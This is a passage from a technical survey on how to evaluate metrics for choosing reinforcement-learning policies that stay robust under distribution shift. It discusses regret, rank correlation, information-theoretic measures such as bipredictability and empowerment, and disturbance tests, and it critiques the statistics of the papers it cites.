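The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the metric puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest return gap to any misordered partner, then averages these gaps over all policies. In the example, B and D each have a worst violation of 4 and the other policies have none, so the result is 8/6, or 1.33. Using baseline return as the metric gives 29.7, largely because it ranks C above D even though C's shifted return is 43 points lower.

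Rank correlation and maximum rank violation can disagree. In the tests of five robot policies, SIMPLER (the set of simulated environments that Li and colleagues built) had a rank correlation of 0.70 under changes of appearance and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.102. VLA-Arena, tested with unfamiliar objects, had a lower rank correlation, 0.50, but a violation of only 0.035, because the policies it ranked in the wrong order had similar success rates. The violation is in units of return, so it can be compared between tests that measure success rates but not between tasks with different reward scales.

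### What a wrong choice costs

Someone who will deploy one policy cares most about selection regret:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi \in C} J_T(\pi) - J_T(\hat{\pi})$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the chosen policy. The metric leads to D and a regret of 4. Baseline return leads to A and a regret of 22, while a random pick has an expected regret of 19.8. So baseline return does slightly worse than chance here even though its rank correlation is positive. The correlation reflects the whole list, and the regret depends on a single entry.

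Regret is erratic because a small change in one policy's score can change which policy is chosen. If B's baseline return had been 101 instead of 99, choosing by baseline return would have had no regret. Validation should therefore average regret over many candidate sets or training runs. To combine tasks with different reward scales, researchers often divide regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates. This gives 0.09 for the metric, 0.47 for baseline return and 0.42 for a random pick. Raw regret should be reported alongside normalized regret, because choosing the worst of several nearly equal policies also gives a normalized regret of 1.

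Teams that can try a few policies in the target environment need a different measure. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses regret at $k$, the gap between the best candidate overall and the best among the metric's top $k$. The metric's top two are D and B, and the top two by baseline return are A and B. Both pairs include B, the best policy, so both have zero regret. In this example, a team that can run two reliable trials would gain nothing by using the metric instead of baseline return, but a team that can run none would gain 18 points.

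*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with treatment policies in healthcare, reports both regret and rank correlation because it uses the ranking to find a promising subset before the final choice. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) includes top-$k$ precision, which judges a whole shortlist by the share of the truly best $k$ policies that appear in the metric's top $k$. With $k = 3$, the metric's top three includes all of the best three policies, while baseline return's includes one. These papers rank policies using logged data, often with rewards, but the measures apply to any selection metric.

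### A metric that only restates baseline return

A metric can correlate highly with target return and still be useless if it adds no information beyond baseline return. For instance, a policy's movements might become smoother as it learns its task. Across early and late checkpoints, smoother policies would then do better under shift, but so would policies with higher baseline return.

One check is the partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that baseline return can account for. If $m$ is the metric, $t$ the target return and $b$ the baseline return, and each $\rho$ is a rank correlation, then

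$$\rho_{mt \cdot b} = \frac{\rho_{mt} - \rho_{mb}\,\rho_{bt}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{mb}^2)(1-\rho_{bt}^2)}}$$

In the six-policy example, the metric is almost unrelated to baseline return ($\rho_{mb} = 0.09$), so controlling for baseline return leaves its correlation with target return at about 0.95. Many papers would report a correlation of 0.60 with target return as a success, but a metric with that correlation may add almost no information beyond baseline return. If its correlation with baseline return is 0.85, and baseline return's correlation with target return is 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.01.

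Measurement noise can make this check misleading. When baseline returns come from only a few episodes, any metric that acts as a second rough estimate of the same return will have a positive partial correlation, even though running more baseline episodes would provide the same information. The partial correlation is also imprecise when there are as few as six policies.

Another approach is to compare only candidates with the same baseline performance. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues did the equivalent with classifiers by stopping each one's training when its loss, the error that training minimizes, reached 0.01. Otherwise the loss alone could have predicted how well a classifier would generalize. Because they estimated the loss from samples, the classifiers stopped at slightly different values, and even these differences had a Kendall correlation of 0.15 with the generalization gap. For policies,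 this approach would mean validating the metric on candidates within a narrow band of baseline return, measured over many episodes.

Selection metrics should be compared mainly by the choices they lead to. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers tested on altered images, compares selection by individual measures with baselines that use clean data. A new metric for policies should be tested in a similar way, and should give lower regret than baseline return when both are used to select from the same candidate sets.

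### Differences between algorithms that vanish among seeds

Suppose a candidate set has three seeds from each of two algorithms, and every seed of the first algorithm does better under shift than every seed of the second. A metric that ranks the first algorithm's policies above the second's, but orders the seeds within each algorithm at random, will have an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 with performance under shift. This could easily happen by accident if, for example, one algorithm trains its policies to act more randomly and the metric measures randomness.

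Such a metric would help someone choose between the two algorithms but not among ten seeds of the same algorithm, and the pooled correlation does not show this limitation.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues built their classifiers to expose this problem. They varied seven training settings, such as learning rate and number of layers, with three values for each. Across all the models, a hypothetical measure that captures only the number of layers and is otherwise random would have a Kendall correlation of 0.36 with the generalization gap. When they compared only models that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, the same measure scored 0.11. For policies, a researcher can compute the correlation separately among the seeds of each algorithm, then average across algorithms.

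Pooling tasks creates the same risk. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, correlates simulated and real success over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy in the simulator and on the robot, the correlation will be positive even if simulated success does not distinguish one method from another. *H2RBench* also reports the mean maximum rank violation, which avoids this problem because it is computed from the order of methods within each task.

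An average can hide failures even when it is taken over properly separated groups. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training experiments to see whether each could predict which way the generalization error would move. Some did well on average, but every measure was wrong every time under at least one kind of change to the training setup.

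The path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network, was among the better measures in the 2019 experiments, with a controlled correlation of 0.31. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, later reported that a small change in learning rate, or a switch between similar training algorithms, can reverse the path norm's trend along a learning curve while barely affecting the network's performance. Both studies tested classifiers rather than policies, so they don't establish that metrics for policies are equally fragile. They are still a good reason to report the worst group as well as the average, and to repeat the validation whenever the training recipe changes.

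### Good rankings that fail at the top

A metric can rank nearly all candidate policies correctly and still lead to a poor choice. If it orders 12 candidates perfectly except that it puts the fifth best first, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.93. Whether the mistake matters depends on how much worse the fifth-best policy performs than the best.

Kim and colleagues trained imitation policies on eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten seeds per task and 12 checkpoints per run, and tested each checkpoint in 200 trials. Their metric, RACE, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 when it used held-out demonstrations. It ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in the top three in 75%, compared with about 8% and 25% for a random ranking. Although RACE usually missed the best checkpoint, its average normalized regret was only 0.08, so the checkpoint it chose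 was usually not much worse. The trials involved no shift to a new target environment, and the results could be worse with one.

Two of the other metrics rank differently depending on the measure. The policy's loss on held-out demonstrations identified the best checkpoint in 31% of runs, against 25% for the off-manifold norm. But the loss had higher normalized regret (0.24 against 0.15), so its wrong picks were worse on average. Someone who wants to avoid a bad deployment would prefer the off-manifold norm on these averages, though the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the loss's Spearman correlation ran from 0.01 to 0.93 because results varied widely between tasks and seeds.

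A simple check for this problem is to drop the weaker half of the candidates by baseline return and recompute everything on the rest. The correlation will normally fall, because the remaining policies are more alike and noise matters more. If it disappears, the metric may still be useful for discarding bad policies, but it hasn't been shown to help make the final choice.

### Metrics that did not carry over

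Researchers working on disentangled representations faced the selection problem some years earlier. A disentangled representation describes an image as a list of numbers, with a separate entry for each factor, such as an object's shape or position. Methods for learning these representations use no labels, but measuring their success does, so a user without labels has to choose a trained model some other way.

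In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, six strengths of the main training penalty, seven data sets and 50 seeds. They first tried scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its input, and found no clear pattern in how these scores related to disentanglement.

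They then tried settings that had worked elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they used one seed to find the method and penalty with the highest disentanglement score, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen one, counting ties as wins.

| Where the chosen setting was tested | At least as good as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same disentanglement metric | 80.7% |
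| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different metric | 54.9% |

The advantage over a coin toss was large only when nothing but the seed changed. Most of it disappeared when either the data set or the definition of success changed, and almost all of it disappeared when both did. Part of the difficulty is that method and penalty together explained only 59% of the variation in scores on average. The seed explained the rest, so even a perfect rule for choosing settings would not distinguish good seeds from bad ones.

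In a more recent experiment that is closer to reinforcement learning, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) studied simulated people who serve as partners while a robot trains. They built eight models of highway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, trained robot policies against each, and tested every policy against a full set of models fitted to separate human data. They asked whether common measures of how well a model's movements resemble or cover real ones would pick the model that produced the best policy. The candidates were training partners, not finished policies, but the validation problem is the same.

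No measure was reliable in both domains. Fréchet distance compares the overall distributions of generated and recorded movements. In every configuration tested on the handover task, selecting a model by this distance led to the worst policy, for a normalized regret of 1.00. On the highway, its regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85, depending on how the movements were encoded. Density measures how closely generated movements cluster around real ones. Its regret was at most 0.07 in the handover task, but mostly between 0.44 and 0.61 on the highway when a neural network encoded the movements.

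With only six or eight models to choose from, one different pick can move the regret from 0 to 1, so the individual figures are not precise. The paper's benchmark for random selection is also questionable because it averages the regret of all the measures, which is the expected regret of choosing a measure at random. Choosing a model at random would give the average regret over models, which is 19.8 in the six-policy example.

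Neither weakness explains why the results differ between domains. Comparing the distribution of accelerations selected a nearly optimal driver model, with a regret of 0.01, but the worst available handover model. A researcher who had validated that measure on highway driving would therefore have been wrong to rely on it for handovers.

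## Metrics computed from undisturbed baseline behaviour

The metrics that are easiest to compute need only ordinary runs in the baseline environment or training logs. Metrics based on ordinary runs give the same score to two policies that act identically in the baseline environment, like the coin-seeker and the right-mover in CoinRun. Most real candidates behave at least slightly differently, so these metrics can still rank them, but the ranking may be unrelated to robustness. Of the metrics below, researchers have used only the last one to choose between trained policies.

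| Metric | What it measures | Tested as |
|---|---|---|
| Bipredictability | How well observations and actions predict outcomes, relative to how much all three vary | Monitor |
| Total correlation | How much the steps of a run reveal about one another | Training objective |
| Trajectory entropy | How unpredictable the actions remain once the observations are known | Training objective |
| Policy information | How much the choice of action depends on the state | Training objective |
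| Cumulative action entropy | How many safe actions a policy keeps open | Training objective |
| Empowerment | How many outcomes an agent could bring about from a state | Pre-training objective |
| Uncertainty-guided score | Training reward on the questions that left a language model least certain | Selector |

### Bipredictability

The entropy $H(X)$ of a variable is its uncertainty in bits, which is zero if the variable never changes and one for a fair coin. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, combine these quantities for an observation $O$, an action $A$ and the next observation $O'$, which they treat as the outcome:

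$$P = \frac{I(O, A;\, O')}{H(O) + H(A) + H(O')}$$

They call $P$ bipredictability. The shared information cannot exceed either $H(O')$ or $H(O)+H(A)$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so $P$ never exceeds 1/2.

A disturbance that weakens the link between actions and their effects should change $P$ quickly, whereas reward may take longer to fall, which is a reason to use $P$ for monitoring. Using $P$ to select policies also requires assuming that policies with a tighter link before a shift perform better after it.

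Hafez and colleagues measured $P$ in 21 agents trained to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run forward. The average was 0.33, with a spread of 0.02. They attribute the gap between this value and 1/2 to an "informational cost of agency", which a policy pays when its actions depend on its observations. Three small worlds help to test that interpretation:

| World | $H(O)$ | $H(A)$ | $H(O')$ | Shared information | $P$ |
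|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action is constant and the world copies its state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The action is a coin toss and the outcome copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The action copies the observation and the outcome copies the action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

When actions depend on observations, the two share information, which does lower the highest possible $P$, as claimed. The maximum becomes $1/2 - I(O;A)/2C$, where $C$ is the sum of the three entropies. In the last world this maximum is exactly 1/3. But the coin toss also gives 1/3 without responding to anything, so a measured $P$ of 1/3 is not evidence that a policy responds to its observations.

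A value near a third is unsurprising for another reason. Each outcome is also the next step's observation, so $H(O')$ and $H(O)$ are almost equal over any long window. If the observation and action nearly determine the outcome, then

$$P \approx \frac{H(O)}{2H(O) + H(A)}$$

This equals 1/3 whenever actions vary as much as observations, and 1/2 when there are no actions. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) ran 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. The average $P$ was between 0.47 and 0.48, consistent with the value of 1/2. They present the contrast with HalfCheetah as a signature of agency, but random motor commands could produce it too.

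A second signal is the uncertainty about outcomes given causes minus the uncertainty about causes given outcomes. By the same algebra, it reduces to roughly $-H(A \mid O)$, the negative of the variation in actions that observations leave unexplained. It is therefore close to zero for the pendulum, which has no actions, and it averaged −0.56 for HalfCheetah. The two papers interpret the negative sign in opposite ways. The definition supports the theory paper's interpretation, that causes are harder to infer from outcomes than outcomes are from causes.

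Small samples may also push $P$ towards 1/3. Hafez and colleagues sorted each of HalfCheetah's 17 observed variables and six actions into three bins, grouped them by body part, and estimated entropies from windows of 300 steps. Six variables with three bins each have 729 possible combinations, but a window has only 300 steps. If every combination in a window were different, the three entropies and the shared information would all equal $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits, and $P$ would be 1/3 even for random numbers. Real windows are less extreme because a running gait repeats itself, but *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that raw frequencies tend to underestimate entropy and overestimate information. The size of the error depends on how many combinations a policy visits, so differences in $P$ between candidates could partly reflect how varied their movements are.

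Better estimators can reduce this bias, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the data, any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. The number of samples needed to certify a given amount of mutual information therefore grows exponentially with that amount.

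### Detecting a disturbance and ranking policies

The main experiment tested $P$ as a monitor. Each of the 21 agents ran for 50 episodes, and from the fifteenth onwards the researchers introduced one of eight disturbances, such as 1% observation noise, a 10-newton push or 10% stronger gravity. The monitor raised an alarm when any of four signals ($P$, the two uncertainties and their difference) moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. It detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that applied the same rule to reward. $P$ alone detected 73.2%. The median detection delay was 42 windows for the four signals together and 184 for reward.

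These rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, and Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated test to measure one. Each trial had about 700 windows after the disturbance began. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, an undisturbed signal would cross the threshold at least once in about 85% of trials. The windows overlap heavily, so the real figure should be lower, but even 117 windows with no overlap would give 27% for each signal. The combined monitor has four signals that can raise an alarm in each window, while reward is only one, so the comparison also favours the combined monitor.

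Even a perfect monitor could be a poor selector, because it compares a policy with its own past rather than with other policies. Detecting slight noise also counts as a success for a monitor even when the noise doesn't lower the policy's return, but such detections are irrelevant when selecting for target return.

Ranking by $P$ has two further problems. The HalfCheetah policies had baseline returns from about 6,000 to 17,000, yet their values of $P$ were nearly the same. So narrow a spread leaves little to rank by, unless the small differences are repeatable and related to robustness. Nor is it clear which end of the ranking is better, because Hafez and colleagues treat a fall in $P$ as a loss of coordination and a rise as rigidity. (Causal emergence, which asks how much more a whole system predicts about its future than its parts do, applies related quantities to an agent's internal activity.)

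### Simple and predictable behaviour

A policy that reacts to every small change in its observations will also react to sensor noise. Several research groups have therefore trained policies to behave simply, hoping to make them harder to disturb.

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, measure simplicity by the information that a joint description of a whole run saves over separate descriptions of its parts:

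$$C(x_1;\dots;x_n) = \sum_i H(x_i) - H(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose a walker alternates left and right steps and chooses the first foot at random. Describing ten steps separately takes ten bits, but describing them jointly takes only one, because the first step determines the rest. The total correlation is the difference, nine bits. If the walker chose every step independently at random, the total correlation would be zero.

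Their method adds a multiple of this quantity to the return during training. The exact value is too hard to compute, so the method rewards the policy when learned models can predict its next action and its next internal summary of the observations from what came before. The researchers compared it with SAC, the algorithm it extends, on eight simulated control tasks with 20 seeds each. It did not lower return overall, and the average score rose from 683 to 933 on a one-legged standing task and from 738 to 944 on a four-legged walking task.

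The new policies also had the highest average return under observation noise, action noise and small changes in body mass, but part of that advantage existed before any disturbance. The Walker Stand task gives a cleaner comparison because the two methods had almost the same baseline score, 983 and 985. On that task, the total-correlation policies outperformed SAC under observation noise, action noise and large mass changes. This is close to the missing test of whether candidates with tied baseline returns perform differently under shift, though it compares averages for two training methods instead of individual policies. Setting a higher target for total correlation on the same task made the policies more robust without lowering their baseline return.

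You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, penalize the uncertainty that remains about a policy's actions once its observations are known:

$$H(a_{1:T-1} \mid z_{1:T})$$

Here $z_t$ is the policy's internal summary of the observation at step $t$. They tested six locomotion tasks, again with 20 seeds each, and reported the share of baseline return that each method kept. Two of their comparison methods also encourage simplicity. RPC limits the information a policy takes from its observations, and LZ-SAC rewards actions that are predictable from earlier ones.

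| Disturbance | Trajectory entropy | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass increased by half | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Action noise of 0.30 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
| Observation noise of 0.10 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

The trajectory-entropy policies have a clear advantage over SAC for the mass change, but an advantage of about one percentage point for the two kinds of noise. Their advantage looks much larger in absolute returns. Under the strongest action noise, they had a normalized return of 0.89 against 0.56 for RPC, even though RPC kept a slightly larger share of its undisturbed return. Most of that gap therefore existed before the noise was added.

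The LZ-SAC results are some evidence against the idea that predictable policies are robust. LZ-SAC trains policies to act predictably, yet under strong action noise it kept much less of its return than SAC, whose walking gait You et al. found the most erratic of the four. They also point out that predictability can directly hurt performance in tasks such as poker.

A third approach limits how much a policy uses the state at all. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, penalize the mutual information between states and actions:

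$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}\right]$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ overall. A policy that always moves right has a value of zero. One that uses four actions equally often, with the state fully determining which, has a value of two bits.

In this experiment, agents learned to cross small grids with hazards that moved every 100 episodes. With a stronger penalty, performance fell less after each move, but the return that agents eventually reached on each map was also lower. Some of the apparent robustness therefore came from starting at a lower return. Under the strongest penalties, performance could even rise after a move because the agents had not finished learning the previous map. Agents also kept learning after each move, so the experiment measured adaptation, not how a policy copes with change once training has ended.

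### Why a successful training objective may not be a good selector

These experiments show that training for simplicity can produce more robust policies, but not that the simplest of several finished policies is the most robust.

The total-correlation method adds an objective that favours simple behaviour, but it also trains an encoder that summarizes observations, and better summaries could account for the added robustness. Simplicity might then distinguish this method's policies from SAC's without predicting which seeds within each method are more robust, and a correlation pooled over both methods would hide this.

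You and your colleagues trained 20 seeds per method on each task, which is enough for a direct test. Someone could measure the simplicity of each seed's undisturbed behaviour and correlate it with that seed's return under noise, separately for each method and task. The result would matter most among seeds with similar baseline returns.

The test needs a version of the metric that works on finished policies. The bound used for total-correlation training doesn't, because it is always negative and total correlation never is. It can guide training, but You et al. acknowledge that it cannot estimate the actual total correlation. They also measured simplicity by rounding recorded observations and actions to one decimal place and compressing the file with bzip2. This works on any policy, but it is not equivalent to total correlation. A robot that never moves produces a tiny file and would rank first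 by file size, but its total correlation is zero, the same as for random movement.

Exact trajectory entropy cannot distinguish between policies that always take their most likely action, however erratic they look, because the observations completely determine their actions. Many teams deploy policies this way. In practice, the score would come from the errors of a particular prediction model, and a different model might rank the policies differently.

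Policy information is easy to calculate when there are few states and actions, but it is lowest for a policy whose actions do not depend on its observations. Sensor noise cannot harm such a policy, but the policy may be useless. Any selector that favours simple policies must therefore also require a minimum baseline return.

### Room for error

Two policies can earn the same return when one runs along the edge of a cliff and the other stays a few steps back. The second has more room for error if something knocks it off course. A metric computed from undisturbed runs can detect this difference if it counts the right options.

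Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, start from the idea of a viable action, one after which the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely. In a grid where an agent can move in four directions, a square beside the cliff has three viable actions. A policy that never risks failure can spread its choices over only those three, which limits its action entropy there to $\ln 3$, or 1.10, compared with $\ln 4$, or 1.39, in the open. Massiani and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the entropy that a safe policy $\pi$ accumulates from state $x$ onwards:

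$$\bar{S}(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t))\right]$$

One safe policy counts as at least as robust as another if its total is at least as high from every viable state. If each has the higher total from some states, the definition does not rank them.

They tested this quantity as a training objective by training SAC policies with penalties for failure and different weights on entropy. They then ran each policy's most likely action with added noise. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards an angle it could not hold safely. At one noise level, policies trained with the lowest entropy weight avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those with a weight four times as high always avoided it. The more robust policies earned a lower return because they kept the pendulum closer to upright. On a hopping task, some policies with high entropy weights stood still.

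Ranking finished policies by this metric would require the stochastic version of each policy, because always taking the most likely action gives zero entropy. Candidates from algorithms that produce only deterministic policies would all tie. High entropy can also mean that a policy has learned nothing, which is why the definition covers only policies that are already safe.

It is also unclear whether a trained policy with higher or lower entropy should rank as more robust. Massiani and colleagues associate robustness with high action entropy, whereas the trajectory-entropy method trains policies to take actions that are easy to predict. These results are compatible, since the trajectory-entropy method also keeps SAC's usual bonus for random actions and the experiments used different tasks, but together they give no general reason to prefer either direction.

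Counting the viable actions in each state that a policy visits seems simpler, but it can miss differences in robustness. The measure is off-policy, so it counts actions whether or not the policy would take them. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample with two routes. A disturbance on either route can push the agent into the same bad state, but the first route offers more chances to avoid or delay this. The second route has an additional viable action that leads straight to the bad state. The measure counts this action as extra room for error because the agent can still technically avoid failure from the bad state, so the two policies get the same score.

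Cumulative entropy avoids the tie because a policy gets credit for an option only if it sometimes takes that option, and it must then continue from the resulting state. Another solution is to count how many options remain in the long run after each action, but calculating that is itself a reinforcement-learning problem.

### Empowerment

Empowerment also concerns the options available to an agent, but it counts the outcomes an agent could bring about, whether or not they are safe. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define it for a state $s$ as

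$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(s'; a \mid s)$$

This is the most information that the choice of action could carry about the next state $s'$. If nothing is random, it is the logarithm of the number of states within reach. An agent that can wait or move in four directions has five possible next squares in the open, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave it where it is, so it has three, or 1.6 bits.

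Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it depends only on the state, whereas bipredictability depends on what the policy actually does. Empowerment can therefore rank policies only indirectly, for example by averaging the empowerment of the states they visit. Like counting viable actions, that average would reward options a policy never uses. It could also reward being near a cliff, because falling off counts as one more possible outcome.

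The results depend on how many steps ahead the metric looks. Over 32 steps in a small grid, an agent can reach most squares from most others, so nearly all states have the same empowerment. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up empowerment over many horizons and give less weight to the longer ones. When they used this total as a reward for training agents before giving them a task, the agents then learned tasks faster. This does not show how a finished policy would perform after a shift.

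### Choosing language-model checkpoints from training logs

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested its metric by using it to choose checkpoints. During reinforcement finetuning, a model writes several answers to each question, each of which receives a reward. The training program already calculates the probability of every answer, so the metric needs no further runs of the model.

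To score a checkpoint, the method looks at the questions from the training steps just before it. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) to question $s$, uncertainty is the average negative log-probability per token:

$$u(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a^t \mid a^{<t}, s)$$

The method averages this over the eight answers to each question, keeps the most uncertain $p$% of questions, and scores the checkpoint by its average reward on them. Easy questions can dominate the overall training reward and hide differences on hard ones. Splitting scores by difficulty revealed such differences in the five mathematics models that Chen and colleagues trained. The method here uses the model's own uncertainty instead of difficulty labels.

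The researchers trained three small models, each with at most about a billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. They used three seeds for each combination and saved ten checkpoints per run. They then tested the selected checkpoints under a real shift, using four other problem sets, some much harder than the training problems. They compared the metric with four other ways to choose a checkpoint: average training reward, reward on separate validation questions, reward on the training questions with the highest rewards, and taking the last checkpoint.

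Three models and four test sets gave 12 comparisons for each training set. The uncertainty-guided choice was best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 for the three training sets, and the runner-up was best in 4, 2 and 3. Validation reward, which requires extra computation, was best in none of the 12 comparisons for the second training set, where the uncertainty-guided choice did best.

However, test results influenced the metric. For each combination of model and training set, Nguyen and colleagues chose the value of $p$ that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test sets. Counting ties for first place, the metric had the highest average accuracy in 8 of 9 comparisons on MATH-500 and in 13 of 27 on the other three sets. The result on the other three sets is fairer, but choosing $p$ on MATH-500 may still have inflated it, because a checkpoint that does well on one mathematics test will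 often do well on another. Even so, 13 of 27 is better than the one in five expected if all five methods were equally good and never tied.

The scores also use few questions. With eight questions per training step, a 100-step window contains 800, and the 3% setting used for one model keeps 24 of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that ten-step windows worked about as well for that model, but 3% of 80 questions is two or three. A score based on so few questions should be very noisy. If it still selects equally good checkpoints, the candidates may differ too little for the choice to matter much.

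Counting wins also gives a narrow lead the same weight as a large one. The biggest gains were often on AMC 2023, a set of about 50 competition problems. For the strongest model trained on variations of grade-school problems, the chosen checkpoints averaged 56.7% on this set, compared with 52.5% for those chosen by validation reward, a difference of about two problems. On a set of Olympiad problems, the same model's chosen checkpoints averaged 24.4%, below the 26.7% for those chosen by ordinary training reward.

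## Metrics computed by disturbing the policy in the baseline simulator

In a disturbance test, the tester runs each candidate in the baseline simulator while deliberately altering its actions, observations, states or weights. The score is usually the average return under the disturbance:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi, M_\delta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of disturbances the tester chooses, such as action noise of a certain size, and $M_\delta$ is the simulator with disturbance $\delta$ applied. This score can distinguish two policies that act identically in ordinary runs, because the disturbance may lead them into situations where they act differently.

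The test needs no data from the target, so it meets the strict definition of unsupervised selection. But choosing $\mathcal{D}$ means guessing what the target is like. In CoinRun, moving the coin would favour the coin-seeker, and making it invisible would favour the right-mover.

### Choosing a seed by its success under action noise

Yin and colleagues trained policies for inserting a peg with several seeds, measured each policy's success rate in the simulator with noise added to its actions, and kept the one with the highest rate. The policies had learned different behaviours. Some turned the peg around by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real arm because it required precise timing and accurate gripper behaviour.

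Action noise was a reasonable choice because the simulated arm did not move exactly like the real one. Tuning reduced the difference between their joint angles on a test movement from about 7 degrees to less than 2, and the noise crudely imitates the remaining error. The tuning used recordings from the real arm, so the procedure relied on some target data, though not on rewards.

Yin and colleagues write that success under noise "correlates well with real-world performance". They give no correlation coefficient, number of seeds or noise level, and no hardware results for the seeds they rejected. The final peg policy's 85% success on hardware does not show that the ranking was correct. They probably compared only a few seeds, because each seed tested on the real arm would have needed its own image-based copy, which took about two days to train. With only three seeds, a random ranking would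 match the hardware ranking exactly one time in six.

Only 9 of the 41 hardware trials succeeded without a second grasp or insertion, so most of the policy's successes came from recovering after a failed attempt. Policies that can recover score better on a noise test, which may be why the test helped. It could still miss other weaknesses. For example, a policy might tolerate noisy actions but rely on turning the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed on hardware because the simulated contact forces were slightly wrong.

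### Starting from unfamiliar states

An older approach changes the policy's starting state rather than its actions. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide states into those an agent visits when following its own policy, those it could reach but doesn't, and those that no policy can reach from the usual start. They describe three ways to put an agent into reachable states off its usual path: making it take $k$ random actions, starting it from a point in a human's game, or starting it midway through another agent's run. All three need only the training environment.

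Testing a policy in unreachable states requires editing the simulator. In the Atari game Amidar, a player earns points by moving along the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the game began. Although this left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, its reward fell by a factor of about ten.

For selection, every candidate should start from the same states, because even an optimal policy would earn less reward from some states than from others. Random actions don't guarantee this, since they lead each candidate somewhere different. Starting from other agents' runs is easier to make fair, because the tester can take an equal number of states from each candidate's runs and start every candidate from all of them.

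A policy may do well on such a test only because its training covered the same states. Yin and colleagues took starting states from demonstrations, disturbed them with forces, and measured how much of its success rate each training method kept. Their own method lost very little, while the other methods' success rates fell quickly. But it trains policies from an unusually wide range of starting states, so the disturbed states were probably closer to those its policies had trained on.

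### Return after a small change to the weights

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, examined how a policy's return changes after one more training update. They took 600 policies from three algorithms, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. For each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each using a different batch of data, and measured the return $Y$ of every updated copy. The left-tail probability is

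$$\mathrm{LTP} = P\big[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\big]$$

which is the chance that a single update cuts the return to less than half its most common value. If 80 of the 1,000 updates do this, the probability is 8%.

On a simulated four-legged robot, policies with similar average returns had left-tail probabilities ranging from zero to roughly 10%. In several locomotion tasks, the failing copies moved much like the successful ones until a sudden misstep. In one pair of hopping policies with similar returns, the fragile policy had a faster, curved gait, while the stable one stayed upright.

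Rahn and colleagues suggest that the stable policies may also cope better with disturbances in deployment, but they didn't test this. The metric needs the training algorithm and suitable training data as well as the finished network. Scores from different algorithms are hard to compare because each algorithm updates the policy differently.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried to connect tolerance of weight changes to tolerance of action changes. They call a policy flat to distance $\mathcal{E}$ if its return stays the same after any weight change of length up to $\mathcal{E}$. A small weight change $\epsilon$ shifts the policy's average action by about $J\epsilon$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each part of the action changes with each weight. If return survives every small weight change, it should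 therefore also survive the action changes these produce. Their result for the largest harmless action disturbance $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \le \lVert J \rVert\,\mathcal{E} + O(\mathcal{E}^2)$$

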